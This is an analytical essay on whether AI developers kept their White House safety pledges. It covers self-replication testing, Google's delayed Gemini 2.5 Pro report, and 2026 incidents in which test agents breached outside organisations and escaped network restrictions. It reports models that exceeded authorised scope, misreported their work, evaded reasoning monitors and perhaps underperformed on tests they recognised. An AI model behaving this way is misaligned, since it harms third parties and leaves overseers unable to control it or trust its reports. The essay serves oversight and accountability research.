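In July 2024, Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* reported that Meta and Microsoft did not appear to test for self-replication. The pledge names self-replication as one of its five risks, so a company that doesn't test for it has much less room to argue that the wording doesn't require it. The finding came from Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher who rated developers for AI Lab Watch. This apparent breach of the text is more notable because he thought most companies were technically meeting most of their White House commitments, though often with weak implementation.

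A Meta spokesperson confirmed that the company did not specifically test for self-replication. It did test how well its models could hack without human help, an ability that a model might develop before it could copy itself. Transformer printed no reply from Microsoft, so the only evidence against Microsoft is that Stein-Perlman found no sign of such tests.

Meta's answer has some merit, because a model that can't hack will have difficulty taking over other people's computers. But a model could also spread by earning money and renting a server, and UK AISI's RepliBench covers both of those skills. The gap matters more at Meta than at most companies because Meta published the weights of its Llama models for anyone to download. A Llama model would not have to steal its own weights, which could be among the hardest steps for a closed model.

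The July text gave both companies a better defence because it covers only models more powerful overall than the best models of mid-2023, which included GPT-4. Meta could have argued that the models it had released by then did not exceed GPT-4. Microsoft, whose main AI products relied heavily on OpenAI's models, could have pointed to OpenAI's tests. Meta didn't say in its reply to Transformer that it was outside the pledge's scope, and it presumably would have if it had believed so.

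By the end of 2024, neither company had published enough to earn the point that Wang and colleagues awarded for covering all the listed risks. METR's 2026 study of rogue deployments inside Meta and three other companies examined a related danger, but in internal use rather than public releases.

### Gemini 2.5 Pro and the late report

On 25 March 2025 Google let anyone use Gemini 2.5 Pro for free and published nothing about its safety testing, according to the timeline in PauseAI's *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises*. Google promoted the model as its most capable yet. PauseAI campaigns against Google's conduct, but the main dates are easy to check. Fortune (2025) reported on 9 April that critics saw the missing safety report as a violation of promises Google had made to the US government and at an international summit.

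The relevant wording is mostly in commitment 6, where Google promised to "publish reports for all new significant model public releases within scope". Transformer quoted it when calling the release one of the most irresponsible in recent memory. Under the red-teaming pledge, companies will also disclose their testing procedures in these reports, so a company that publishes no report breaks both commitments.

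On 3 April, Google's head of product for Gemini gave TechCrunch the company's first explanation, which was that the release was "experimental". Neither version of the commitments has an exception for experiments. A company might reasonably say that a trial with a few hundred invited users is not a full public release, but it could not reasonably say that about a model anyone can use for free.

Google published its *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* on 16 April 2025, 22 days after the model's launch. In it, Google promised a detailed technical report once the 2.5 series became generally available, along with separate reports on dangerous capabilities. The card was six pages long, and Fortune quoted Kevin Bankston, an AI governance expert, calling its information on safety evaluations "meager". A Google spokesperson said it was "inaccurate" to suggest that the company had reneged on its commitments.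 Google published the fuller report in June.

The strongest argument for Google is that commitment 6 has no deadline. Under a literal reading, Google kept its promise by publishing a report in June on a model released in March. But a report can't help people decide how far to trust a model in the months before it is published. This reading would also allow a company to wait until a newer model had replaced the one the report covers.

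The dispute later moved from publication to outside testing. In August 2025 a group of British lawmakers accused Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, of a breach of trust. The company told Fortune that it was fulfilling its public commitments and that its models, including Gemini 2.5, underwent checks by "U.K. AISI and other third-party testers". It did not say when those checks took place. Google had earlier told Time magazine that it shared Gemini 2.5 with UK AISI only after the March release, so the institute's work could not have informed the decision to release it, though other outsiders may have tested the model earlier.

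The public release dates of Gemini 2.5 Pro and its model card show that Google published the card late, without any need for anonymous sources. The delay is poor evidence about the testing itself. Google may have red-teamed the model thoroughly in March and been slow to write up the results, or it may still have been testing while people used the model.

### Tests that reached real companies

The 2023 commitments present testing as a protection against harm and don't address the risk that a test might cause harm. By 2026, models were capable enough for that risk to matter. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) mentions a series of security incidents in which test versions of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models accessed other organisations' platforms online.

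Anthropic disclosed on 30 July 2026 that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured cyber evaluations, some of them months earlier, Anadolu Agency reported. Anthropic's post *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published at the end of August, announced that the company had halted external cyber evaluations.

That July, a group of OpenAI agents left a cyber evaluation while trying to complete their assignment. They compromised outside accounts and got into Hugging Face's systems, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*. On 18 August, Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety.

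A smaller incident followed on 20 September, this time during training. A research model meant to work offline found a gap in OpenAI's network restrictions and reached a public chatbot. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that monitoring alerted OpenAI after 15 minutes, and that OpenAI stopped the training run about two and a half hours later. An agent working at machine speed can do a lot in that time, although this one did little with its access. OpenAI then paused training, evaluation and the use of tools for its most capable models.

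OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, after barring the models from the internet, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Before restarting, OpenAI red-teamed its containment by having teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI says it fixed. METR and Redwood Research had separately found weaknesses in a pilot review, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told them it had patched all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

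OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. This figure is the closest thing to a count of such incidents, but it doesn't give a rate. Readers would need to know how many times OpenAI's agents had run, how serious each incident was, and how many happened during safety tests rather than other work.

These incidents show a conflict within the pledge between informative testing and safe testing. A cyber test is most informative when the model's refusals are switched off and it has good tools and the same internet access as a real attacker, but a mistake also does the most damage under these conditions. UK AISI gave its agents internet access to make the tests realistic, and some of the agents then acted against real people. Moving tests from a company to an outside body, even a government one, therefore doesn't remove the danger. Cutting off internet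 access makes a test safer but less informative about what the model could do outside the test.

The pledge has no clause on containing a model under test or warning people whom a test has harmed, and it doesn't cover research models still in training. The separate promise to protect weights doesn't help, because a model can attack another company without its weights leaving its developer. A company that halts outside cyber tests after an accident acts responsibly but loses the independent check the pledge was meant to provide. It can keep both safety and scrutiny only by delaying its next major release until outsiders can test again.

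### GPT-6.1 Astra, held back after internal tests

On 28 September 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. According to *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026), internal tests had found more deceptive behaviour than in the model's predecessor. In some tests, the model didn't accurately disclose what it had done. It also went beyond the tasks users had authorised without asking, and sometimes used outside tools when this was unsafe. OpenAI said that a different model had caused the 20 September incident.

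Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said GPT-6.1 Astra "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorised scope and on telling users about its work. According to Jain, the model was better than earlier ones at finishing difficult tasks (OpenAI calls the failure to do so "model laziness"), but a model that tries harder to get past obstacles may also override a limit that someone set on purpose.

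Exceeding a user's instructions falls under the pledge's item on tool use, but deception isn't on the list. Nothing in the pledge required OpenAI to hold the model back, and because OpenAI never released it, the company didn't have to publish a report on it. The case is good evidence that internal testing can stop a launch. In 2024 OpenAI scheduled the GPT-4o tests to fit a launch date, but this time it gave up a date that was only weeks away.

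OpenAI also had commercial reasons for the decision. Customers won't keep paying for an agent that misreports its own work, and another incident after the summer's would have hurt the company. The case is therefore weaker evidence of what OpenAI would do with a model that customers liked and that endangered only other people.

Seven weeks later, on 17 November, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026). The blogger thezvi quotes the card's main findings in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. On most alignment tests GPT-6.2 Astra did about as well as GPT-6 Astra, the version already on sale, but it was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. It also showed more signs of recognising tests, and in some tests it was better at evading the monitors that read its written reasoning.

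Poor reporting to users was one of Jain's two reasons for holding back GPT-6.1, so a regression of that kind in its replacement, GPT-6.2, is surprising. GPT-6.2 may have been much better at this than GPT-6.1 and only slightly worse than GPT-6, or OpenAI may have accepted a weakness it would have rejected in September. Press accounts of the decision give no figure for the release threshold, so readers can't tell which explanation is right.

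Test results of this kind are more reliable for ranking models than for predicting how often a model will misbehave. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes a study of models that often reason about what a test is looking for. OpenAI was surprised to find that these models respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Models that did better in the tests still tended to do better in use. This supports OpenAI's method of judging GPT-6.1 against its predecessor, though the study is OpenAI's own.

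Several outside groups also tested GPT-6.2 Astra, and their biology results didn't all agree with OpenAI's. The model scored slightly lower than GPT-6 Astra on OpenAI's tests for the company's High threshold and slightly higher on the more demanding tests for its Critical threshold. SecureBio found a mixture of gains and losses, while Sequitur Research found large improvements. These outside results gave readers a reason to ask whether the model had underperformed, which OpenAI's scores alone would not have done. thezvi suspects that it did, by choice or not, because it detected that it was being tested. That is possible, given how often the model seemed to recognise a test, but the evaluators also used different tasks, which could explain the disagreement without any underperformance.
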